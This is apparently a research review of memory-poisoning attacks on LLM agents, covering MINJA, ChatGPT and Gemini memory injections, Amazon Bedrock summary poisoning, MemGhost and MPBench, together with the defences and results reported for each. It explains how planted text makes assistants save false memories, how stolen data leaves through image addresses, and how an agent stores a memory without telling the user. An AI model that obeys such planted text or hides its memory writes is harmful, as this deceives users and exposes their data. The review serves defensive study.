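| 100 | 82.2% | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

The MINJA paper describes write success as above 90% throughout, but it was 82.2% on MIMIC-III. The paper attributes the lower behavioural success on that dataset to its questions, which are short and similar across patients. They often differ in little more than the patient's number, which has little effect on the embedding. A benign question about another patient's weight can therefore be closer to the victim's query than a planted question about the right patient's procedures. The victim terms on eICU and Webshop are drug and product names, which distinguish the planted records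 more clearly.

On MIMIC-III, the attacker sent each of the 15 questions in five versions, and EHRAgent stores every run, which makes 75 records. Even with 100 benign queries and the four records that EHRAgent starts with, the attacker would have written about 42% of the memory. With 25 benign queries, the share would be about 72%. The benign queries also never mentioned the victim, whereas an agent's memory in a real hospital would probably contain genuine questions about the same patient.

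Other changes to the memory weakened the attack less. Results were similar with six different encoders. An earlier attack on another victim reduced behavioural success from 50.0% to 30.0% for one MIMIC-III pair and from 86.7% to 70.0% for one eICU pair. In a test on RAP with GPT-4o, adding random noise to the embeddings during retrieval, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry, reduced behavioural success only from 97.8% to 95.6%.

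The noise result is less impressive than it sounds. If a query embedding a has length 1 and the noise n changes a stored embedding b, the score becomes

a · (b + n) = a · b + a · n,

and the extra term a · n also has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the invoice example from the first section, the planted record scored 0.96 and the benign one 0.80, so a shift of that size would not have changed their order. Noise can only disrupt the attack when planted and benign records score almost the same. (Developers also add noise to embeddings for privacy, which is a separate question.)

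All three agents stored the model's reasoning verbatim. MINJA did poorly when Wang and colleagues tested it on memory systems that rephrase what they store, which suggests that the attack depends heavily on verbatim storage.

### Detecting the attack queries

The early attack queries state the false claim openly, so a filter that reads queries might catch them. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o as the filter and tried two instructions. Under the first, tailored to EHRAgent, GPT-4o checked whether the query suggested that one entity's data was stored under another. Under the second, it checked only whether the query might contain any risk.

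| Agent and data | Caught, tailored | Caught, general | Benign queries wrongly flagged, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a precise instruction doesn't generalise and a general one flags too many harmless queries. The second conclusion holds only for MIMIC-III. On eICU, the general instruction caught 90% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the benign ones, which many operators would accept. The zeros for the tailored instruction are unsurprising, because the RAP attack relies on a claim that a product is out of stock, not that data is stored under another name. An operator of a shopping agent would write an instruction for shopping. The main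 difficulty is that the operator has to guess in advance what false claim the attacker will use.

*MemIncept*, a later attack, addresses this weakness of MINJA. *MemIncept* argues that effective injections are often visibly malicious, while harmless-looking ones tend to have little effect. It therefore uses an evolutionary search to find a set of queries that each look benign but together push the agent towards the attacker's outcome.

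Dong and colleagues also considered filtering the stored records by their embeddings, but a two-dimensional plot showed planted and benign records thoroughly mixed. This is expected because the final planted questions come straight from the benchmark. A filter that compared the reasoning with the question would have more evidence to use, because the question names one patient and the code looks up another.

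### Who shares a memory?

MINJA needs an agent whose users share one memory. Dong and colleagues defend this as common practice, since agents benefit from many varied records of past tasks. As one example, they cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as a way for users to share saved memories, but that setting lets OpenAI train on a person's content and doesn't put one person's memories into another's prompt.

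Shared memory does exist in other settings, particularly in agents that serve a whole team. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), including Dong, studied such agents in *No Attacker Needed* and found that one user's information can contaminate another's results without any attack.

Separating users also leaves the agent with fewer records for benign questions. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by running the released MINJA attack on EHRAgent with GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the agent wrote code for the wrong patient in 66.7% of the victim's questions. Giving each user a separate memory reduced this to zero, but it also removed 71.4% of the records that the agent would have retrieved for benign questions. The 71.4% figure doesn't measure how much those records had improved the answers.

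Dong and colleagues reply that when users have separate memories, an attacker can hijack the victim's account, which they consider far more feasible than the system-level access that earlier attacks assumed. The comparison is fair, but MINJA was alarming because any user could be the attacker, and that is no longer true if the attacker must first hijack an account. Each hijacked account also gives access to only one memory, and the attacker can often read private data there directly or just tell the agent to remember something. Poisoning would still give them one advantage, because the planted records remain after the owner regains the account and changes the password. But all of MINJA's reported success rates come from shared memories, so they don't show how well it would work through a hijacked account.

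### A re-test with records already in memory

In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested MINJA against a memory that already held genuine records about the victim, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used a health records agent with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested one victim and target pair with one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. They wrote 50 indication prompts and repeated the attack with each.

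In the baseline, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two queries, and the agent retrieved up to three records. The researchers then added six legitimate records, four on general health questions and two on other questions about the victim. Behavioural success fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama.

Doubling the attack queries to four made no noticeable difference, but retrieving more records did:

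| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini, behavioural success | Llama-3.1-8B, behavioural success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

In this paper, "injection success rate" refers to two different measures. For GPT-4o-mini, it falls from 100% to 26.67% once legitimate records are present. The stated explanation is that the agent selects the planted records less often, so the rate here measures retrieval. For Llama, it stays near 100% and measures the share of planted records that enter memory. On this reading, the two results are consistent, because the planted records were in memory but seldom influenced the answer.

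The number of runs is also unclear. Fifty runs can only give multiples of 2%, so rates such as 52.94% and 6.67% must come from a different number of runs. The abstract lists MIMIC-III as the dataset, but the patient numbers are in eICU format. One of the supposedly successful legitimate records also contains a placeholder where the code for a lab test should be.

The agent's search method matters more than any of this. MINJA's main tests compared embeddings, but this agent used Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Every character of the indication prompt therefore makes the planted record a worse match. In the example that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues print, even the shortened prompt adds about 100 characters to the question, so the record is at least about 100 edits from the same question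 without it. The distance between two texts can't exceed the length of the longer one, so any legitimate question of under 100 characters is a closer match than this planted record, whatever its subject. Both of the legitimate questions about the victim are shorter than that.

MINJA deals with this problem by repeatedly shortening the added text until it is gone. The re-test's basic attack stopped after two queries, and in the printed example the second query still contains the whole false claim. The attacker therefore never stored the clean-looking record that MINJA relies on, and planted two records, while Dong and colleagues' attacker could plant 75. The fall to 6.67% is good evidence about a weak version of the attack on an agent that compares spelling, but much weaker evidence about MINJA against a vector store.

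When the agent retrieved ten records, its memory held only ten, six legitimate and four planted, so GPT-4o-mini presumably saw all of them regardless of the search method. It followed the attack in 38% of cases, compared with 62% when it saw only planted records. Correct examples in the prompt seem to weaken the attack even when the agent retrieves the planted records.

The effect of legitimate records is also consistent with the decline that Dong and colleagues found on MIMIC-III. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defences with mathematical guarantees, treats the effect as real and derives a formal bound for it. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. But the total number of records matters less than how many legitimate ones resemble the victim's query more closely than the planted ones do. A newly admitted patient may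 have no such records, even in a very large memory.

### Trust scores that accepted nothing, or the attack

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also designed two defences. The first checks queries before the agent runs them and outputs before the agent stores them. It uses lists of suspicious keywords, a search for dangerous code, and optionally an LLM's judgement. They describe how they would evaluate this defence on its own but report no results for it.

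The second gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score starts from a guard agent's judgement of whether the code is safe, whether it fits the question, and whether the answer is correct. The guard agent runs on the same model as the main agent. Further checks, including a search for phrases that redirect one patient to another, then adjust the score. The agent stores only records with high trust scores. When it later searches its memory, it lowers the scores of older records, drops any record below a threshold, and ranks the rest by both similarity and trust.

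They ran this defence on 101 attack queries with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring stage, and the defence rejected all of them, with no score above 0.4. Only two of the 23 came from attack queries; the guard agent had probably stopped many of the other attacks earlier. Because the defence also rejected the benign records, the memory stayed empty, which prevented poisoning but left the agent with no past records to use.

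With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave them all the maximum score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the 54 attack records from the 28 benign ones. About two thirds of the resulting memory was poisoned. All 82 records also passed a simulation of the later retrieval check with a threshold of 0.5. The 54 attack records contained the word "Knowledge:", which is on the first defence's list of suspicious keywords.

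Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues say that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a security filter, since it admitted any record in which the model had high confidence. The trust score also drew on the dataset's correct answers, which no deployed system would have. The researchers suggest checking any claimed redirection against a database that users can't alter, which would catch the patient swap without relying on the model's confidence. The other main idea, lowering the trust of old records, remains untested because one run stored no records and the other stored only fresh ones. Dong and colleagues had already argued that this offers little protection against MINJA, since the attacker can plant the records shortly before the victim asks.

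## Web pages, emails and links that write to an assistant's memory

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA, but it doesn't stop an attacker who puts text where the victim's assistant will read it. While working for the victim, the assistant then writes the harmful record into the victim's memory. Researchers have demonstrated this on products from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Microsoft has found companies trying a version of it on real users.

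### ChatGPT: a memory that forwards every chat

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, and text on a page it reads can trigger that call. Techzine reports that in one demonstration, ChatGPT saved the user's age as 102. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern.

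A month later Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious version, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. This time the planted memory was an instruction to display an image from the attacker's server and put the user's data in the image's web address. When the app requests that address to load the image, which can be invisible, it sends the data to the attacker. Once the memory was planted, the attacker received everything the user typed and every reply, in that chat and all later ones.

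OpenAI had introduced a check against such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps launched with the same gap. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. Rehberger stresses that the fix stopped the theft of data, but an untrusted page could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories.

ChatGPT loads all of its saved memories into the prompt instead of searching them by vector, according to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). This attack depends on that, because an instruction to forward everything has no particular topic. In an agent with a vector store, a question about dinner recipes would rarely be similar enough to the instruction to retrieve it. The attacker would have to tie the instruction to a subject the user often asks about.

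### Gemini: a save that waits for the user's "yes"

Google's Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it processes untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with a technique he calls delayed tool invocation, described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini write into the summary that it should save certain facts if the user replies with a word such as "yes". The summary ends with a question that invites this reply. When the user answers, Gemini treats the save as the user's own request.

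In a demonstration, Rehberger used this method to plant a nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the Earth is flat in Gemini's memory. When he later asked about his age, Gemini used the false memory. An attentive user could have caught the attack, because the condition appears in the summary on screen and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory.

Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. It had already limited data theft by restricting how Gemini displays links. But Techzine reports that Google then took no further steps against delayed tool invocation, which Rehberger had reported more than a year before the memory attack.

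Gemini also appears to load all its memories into every session. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, reported that the planted memories would be present in all future sessions. If the memories were stored in a vector store instead, a false fact would lose less of its effect than the ChatGPT instruction, because it only does harm when the user asks about something related, and a search is then likely to find it.

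### Amazon Bedrock: a poisoned summary

ChatGPT and Gemini had to choose to save something, but in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, an LLM automatically summarises every session when it ends. The service can keep the summary for up to 365 days. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack that exploits this summary.

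Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. The attacker persuades the victim to give the assistant a link to a malicious page, and the page's text enters the session record that the summarising model reads. Part of that text imitates the markers around the record, so the model treats the attacker's words as its own instructions and copies them into the summary under an invented topic. The live conversation looks normal because the attacker's text targets only the summarising step.

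Days later, the victim returns to book a trip. Bedrock adds the stored summary to the system instructions of every new session, without any vector search. The agent makes the booking and sends the booking details to the attacker by requesting a web address that contains them. Each user has a separate memory, which limits the damage to the person who supplied the link.

Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts but left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional content filter, switched off. Amazon replied that Guardrails provides effective protection when its policy against prompt attacks is enabled. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but reports no tests with them on. It gave a single demonstration, on Amazon Nova Premier, and reported no success rate.

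An agent that kept such summaries in a vector store might be just as exposed. The malicious instructions and the account of the trip would share one record and therefore one embedding. Later travel questions would probably match the account of the trip, and the agent would retrieve the instructions along with it, even though the attacker did nothing to make them similar to the query.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

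*Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy.

Microsoft's security researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools such as the CiteMET software package generate the buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill to add one.

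These numbers are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many memories the assistants saved or whether any recommendation changed, and its story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is hypothetical. The effect of these buttons may be small, since attempts to shift an agent's preferences were the least successful attacks in Xie and colleagues' tests. But the count covers only links in emails, so it excludes buttons that people found while browsing.

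Unlike in the other cases, the text from the buttons arrives as the user's own message, because the click submits it. One of the protections Microsoft lists for Copilot separates the user's requests from outside content, but it would classify this text as a request. Microsoft also filters prompts for known attack patterns and lets users view and delete saved memories. It says several behaviours reported earlier no longer work in Copilot.

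The prompts targeted several assistants, and Microsoft doesn't explain how each one selects memories for a new chat. In a vector store, a record that recommends a company for event planning would be similar to questions about event planning, so vector search would tend to retrieve it for the questions the company cares about.

### One template for many false memories

The product cases show that these attacks can work, but not how often they do. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this for what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about the user that takes effect in a later conversation. The attacker controls one document, can't see the memory, and takes no part in the later conversation. The false memory might be that the user prefers a certain brand, or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

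The researchers wanted a single template that would work with any false memory in any document. They used one LLM, Kimi K2.5, to propose wordings and insert them into documents, which a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then processed. They also used Kimi K2.5 to explain why a wording had failed so that the next one could be improved. After about 200 rounds they had 30 candidates, and they narrowed these to one by testing them on two Claude models. They used none of the six models from the main experiment in the search.

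An optional step prepares the false memory for vector search. The attacker lists likely future queries Q and has an LLM rewrite the memory m in various ways that keep its meaning. The attacker then picks the rewrite m′ with the highest average similarity to those queries:

(1 / |Q|) Σ_q cos(e(m′), e(q)),

where e is an encoder. Suppose two likely queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A memory at (0.28, 0.96) scores 0.28 and 0.80, an average of 0.54. A rewrite at (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.96 and 0.94, an average of 0.95. This does the job of AgentPoison's trigger without requiring the user to type a special phrase, but the attacker has to guess the topic.

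Pulipaka and colleagues tested the template on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference or belief, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as how to use a tool. In one setup, the model itself decided what to save. In the other, a separate memory manager monitored the conversation and saved what it judged important, as Mem0 does. The table gives write success, called "injection rate" in the paper.

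| Model | Conversation, model saves | Action, model saves | Conversation, manager saves | Action, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

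The 99.8% in the paper's abstract is the best of 24 results. As a baseline, the researchers hid the false memory in an invented user review at the end of the document. When the models saved memories themselves, this planted under 5% of the conversation memories in the two GPT models, but 62.4% in Gemini and 79.0% in DeepSeek, so an attack doesn't need to be optimised to work on some assistants. Commercial goals were among the easiest to plant.

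The models' own caution explains only part of the differences. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool the way Claude's or Gemini's product does. But Claude still resisted most action memories in more permissive setups, which suggests that its safety training also contributes. In some cases the researchers had to rely on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, so the exact rates may differ in the real products.

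### When the false memory comes back

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the false memories, mixed them with harmless ones and started new conversations. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory's topic. They ran the requests for action in a simulated environment based on OpenClaw.

In the main retrieval results, an LLM picked the relevant memories instead of a vector search. It selected the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, the rate was 3% to 8% for conversation memories and 13% to 18% for action memories. A vector search also favours records on the topic of the query, so it would probably also retrieve a false memory mostly when the user raises its subject.

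Behavioural success, which the paper calls "adversarial usage rate", counts only conversations in which the false memory was in the prompt. With related requests, it ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek on conversation memories, and from 60% for Claude to 89% for Gemini on action memories. The abstract's figure of 60–89% is this last range, so it leaves out both the conversation memories and the unrelated requests. (The abstract in the *Hidden in Memory* conference listing calls it a share of successful injections, but the paper's results table makes it a share of successful retrievals.)

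With unrelated requests, behavioural success was at most 6% for conversation memories and 17% for action memories. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers put the false memory into the prompt of 100 conversations per group rather than relying on the search to retrieve it. If so, a false memory about one topic would influence few answers on other topics even in assistants that load every memory into every prompt, whereas Rehberger's instruction to forward all messages applied to every answer.

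Claude is more cautious about saving memories than about using them. Once a false conversation memory was in the prompt, Claude used it in 69% of related conversations, more often than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern with Claude Opus 4.6.

From start to finish, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases with conversation memories and related requests, depending on the model. For action memories, the range was 3.0% to 66.0%. The lowest rate was presumably Claude's, because it saved so few of these memories. With unrelated requests, the success rate was at most 5% for every model. An LLM judged whether each response reflected the false memory. It agreed with human judges in 97.5% of the action cases but less often for conversations, where influence is harder to define.

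The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Claude's rate is higher here than in the table because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

### Warning the model about outside content

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the prompt. The first adds a plain warning to the system prompt, telling the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content. The second uses a program called GEPA to refine that warning over many attempts. The third encloses outside content in markers that label it untrusted and adds a strict reminder. The fourth combines these markers with the plain warning.

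They tested each defence against the original attack and against an adaptive one, where they repeated the template search with the defence in place. The table shows write success for conversation memories when the model does its own saving. The result for the original attack is before the arrow, and the result for the adaptive attack is after it.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
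|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | 96.8% → 93.2% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 89.4% → 96.6% |
| Refined warning | 0.0% → 2.6% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% |
| Untrusted markers | 69.6% → 84.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |
| Markers and plain warning | 16.0% → 26.4% | 1.8% → 2.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

Gemini rejected every attack with only the plain warning, and Claude rejected them all under each of the other three defences. Against the adaptive attack, the refined warning was the best defence for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek but the worst of the three stronger defences for Kimi. A developer who tested the refined warning only against the original attack would have thought Kimi nearly safe. Neither form of warning stopped the models from saving memories that users directly asked for.

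Detection looks more promising, although the results provide less evidence about adaptive attackers. A small classifier trained on as few as 125 documents used a model's internal activations to separate poisoned documents from clean ones, and it did so well. Customers of a closed model don't have access to these activations. An LLM that scans documents before the assistant reads them also located most of the planted text.

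### MemGhost: one email that the user never notices

Assistants often show a sign that they have saved a memory, such as Gemini's notice, and a user who sees it can delete the record. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, therefore count an attack as successful only if the agent stores the false memory, says nothing about it to the user, and later acts on it. Their attack, MemGhost, uses a single email, and the attacker never sees the agent's response and can't try again.

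MemGhost is a small language model, based on Qwen-4B, that writes such an email for any given false memory. The researchers trained it on a shadow agent, a simplified copy of a personal assistant with an inbox and memory files. They first collected emails that worked on the shadow agent and trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new emails and learns from a score for each:

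R = R_inj × (R_stl + λ).

R_stl measures how well the agent's reply hides the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. λ is a small constant that ensures an email still gets a positive score if it plants the memory but gets noticed. R_inj is zero if the agent stores nothing. Otherwise, an LLM rates the stored text from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the rating by 0.2 if the text went into storage that the agent has to search.

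Suppose the stored text is rated 0.9, the concealment is rated 0.8, and λ is 0.1. The email scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the text is stored in a file that the agent always loads, but 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.16 if it is stored in searchable storage. The training therefore pushes the attack towards memory that reaches every later prompt.

To test the emails, Zhang and colleagues built WhisperBench, a set of 108 cases with a real mail server. Each case has an inbox with one malicious email among harmless ones, and a question for a later session. They used 52 cases for training and 56 for testing. The agent read its mail either in the foreground, when the user asked for a summary, or in the background, on a schedule. The main tests used agents that keep their memory in files and load the core files in full in every session.

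The table shows write success in the background and the share of all attempts that met all three conditions. The last column shows a baseline that repeatedly revises each email against the shadow agent without training a model. The researchers ran this baseline on only 20 cases.

| Model | Written, background | All three, background | All three, foreground | Baseline, all three, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
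| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 21.4% | 35.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% | 50.0% |

Five handwritten attacks, which just asked the agent to save the memory silently, never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The simplest of them worked on Grok in 78.6% of background runs. MiniMax stored nearly every false memory but did well in the foreground because it tended to print its reasoning, which exposed the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks may be harder to notice in agents with tidier output.

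The benchmark's construction raises the rates for the last stage. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 cases, put each false memory directly into the store of an agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. The 87.5% for GPT-5.4 therefore applies to memories that had already worked on that model. The tests also assume that the email has reached the inbox, so they don't account for spam filters.

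Existing defences failed to stop many of the attacks. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.59% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still stored 49.07% of the false memories. AgentDoG, which reviews everything an agent did, missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. The percentages for DataSentinel, Meta-SecAlign and OpenClaw fit totals of 107 or 108 cases, not 56, so the tests apparently included emails for cases MemGhost had trained on.

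Having the user ask the agent what it had checked and what actions it had taken worked much better. The rate for all three conditions fell from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% for Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4, this is the most effective countermeasure in the paper, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a test that MemGhost partly withstands. However, GPT-5.4 still stored 67.9% of the false memories, so the user has to read the agent's report and delete them. The request also doesn't help when the agent reads mail in the background. Storing claims from emails separately with their source, as *ZoneClaw* (2026) does, requires less work from the user.

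### The same emails against a vector store

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the agents' own memory files with Mem0, which searches memories by embedding. MemGhost was trained only on a file-based agent, with a score that penalised searchable storage. It still met all three conditions in 85.7% of background runs with GPT-5.4, on both OpenClaw and Hermes. The rate on Hermes with its usual files was 82.1%.

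A vector store doesn't prevent this attack, but the test made retrieval easy. Each later question was about the topic of the false memory, and every run began from a clean workspace, so the store presumably held few other records. In MINJA's hospital test, similar legitimate records cut behavioural success by more than half. An assistant with months of genuine notes on the same subject might fail to retrieve the planted one, while an assistant that loads its memory files in full would read it in every session.

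## MPBench and the kinds of memory write that can be exploited

The attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock put text into memory in three different ways: a direct order to save it, an order to save it once the user said "yes", and a summary of the session. Dash and colleagues sorted the ways agents write to memory into four channels, then built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how well an outsider can exploit these channels by planting text that the agent will read.

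### Four write channels and six attacks

The channels differ in what starts the write and what decides its content. In the simplest channel, the agent reads an instruction to save something and saves exactly that. Two of the six attack classes use this channel. In explicit command insertion, a web page might contain an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the extra login step after the password. In conditional command insertion, a document contains an instruction to save something only if the user replies with a word such as "yes" or "ok", as in the attack on Gemini.

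Many agents also have a policy in their system prompt, such as an instruction to save relevant or important information. The model then decides what to keep, so an attacker only has to write something that looks worth keeping. Policy-conformant fact injection presents a false statement as ordinary knowledge, such as a network guide that describes re-entering one's password at an outside address as standard procedure. False precedent insertion imitates the agent's records of its own work. For example, a file describes a successful software setup in which one step fetched settings from the attacker's server. The agent stores this as an experience and repeats the step next time.

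A third channel is compaction, in which the agent condenses a conversation and saves the result when the conversation outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) or the session ends. Compaction prompts typically don't tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a false claim at least three times in a document so that the model treats it as important. The attacker can also make the document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context.

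Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable skill. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker adds a step to the task, and the agent copies it into the skill along with the legitimate steps. Dash and colleagues illustrate this with almost the same setup log as for false precedents, but a skill is more dangerous because the agent follows it step by step. They also expect the damage to grow if the agent refines its skills, because it treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed and may make later steps depend on the planted one. MPBench checks only one later session, so it doesn't test this prediction.

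Dash and colleagues call a payload strong-signal if its text contains a recognisable command or pattern, such as "remember", "from now on" or a condition attached to the user's reply. A weak-signal payload reads like an ordinary fact or work log. They class the two command attacks and compaction poisoning as strong-signal and the other three as weak-signal. Compaction poisoning doesn't fit well in the strong group, because only the most open of its template's three levels of disguise uses commands. The most hidden level blends the claim into the surrounding prose.

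### How MPBench works

MPBench contains 3,240 attack cases (600 for each class except skills, which has 240) and 2,997 benign ones. The researchers generated them from templates with Llama-3.1-70B and spot-checked the results.

Each attack case has two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the payload while doing a job such as handling an email or running a script. An LLM judge then checks the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. In the second session, the user asks about a related subject, and the researchers check whether the agent's response reflects the planted instruction. The benign cases measure false alarms. Some contain information the agent should save, and others contain nothing worth saving.

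The researchers tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with their default settings. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenClaw didn't create skills by itself, so only five of the attack classes apply to it.

In the table, "write" is write success, "behaviour" is behavioural success in cases where the write succeeded, and "both" is the product of the two.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | behaviour | both | Hermes: write | behaviour | both |
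|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
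| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

For conditional commands, the product is 0.679 × 0.138, or about 9%, on OpenClaw and 0.76 × 0.928, or about 71%, on Hermes. OpenClaw stored most of these commands but rarely acted on them later. Averaged over the classes, Hermes stored about twice as many payloads as OpenClaw, but eight times as many attacks succeeded on it from start to finish. The extra class on Hermes, skills, doesn't explain this, since Hermes's averages without it would be 68.3% and 65.3%. The paper's introduction averages the two agents' results, giving 50.46% for writes and 41.05% for later behaviour, and neither figure is close to the result for either agent.

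Hermes stored weak-signal payloads almost as often as strong-signal ones (65.4% against 67.9% on average), but the stored weak-signal payloads changed its behaviour in only 46.4% of cases, against 83.0% for strong-signal ones. Hermes puts its stored memory into every later prompt, so retrieval failure can't explain the difference. The model may have given more weight to a command than to a statement, or it may have had less reason to use the statement when answering the later question.

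Hermes stored explicit commands less often than any other class, and OpenClaw stored them less often than false precedents. One reason may be how MPBench delivers its payloads. For email, Slack messages and web pages, the researchers put the text next to the user's request in a block labelled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it through a tool. They also told the agent to treat the text as untrusted. This warning probably affects direct orders more than plain statements. A conditional command may get around it because the user seems to have consented to the save. An assistant in real use may get no such warning.

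Dash and colleagues say that the delivery method doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, although they list it as a limitation. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when they presented documents and the memory tool differently, so the delivery method may well matter here too.

### Why Hermes was easier to poison

Part of the gap comes from how freely each agent writes to memory. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for Hermes, the agent saves preferences, facts about its surroundings, corrections and completed work without being asked. Users can require approval for each save, but this setting is off by default. False facts that look useful fit this policy, and Hermes stored 64.50% of them, while the more conservative OpenClaw stored 8.33%.

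Attackers can write to an agent's memory even more easily when the agent keeps nearly everything. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent malicious emails and calendar invites to assistants built on five memory systems. Most of their analysis concerns payloads that state false facts or make polite requests. On average, about 98% of the payloads ended up in memory.

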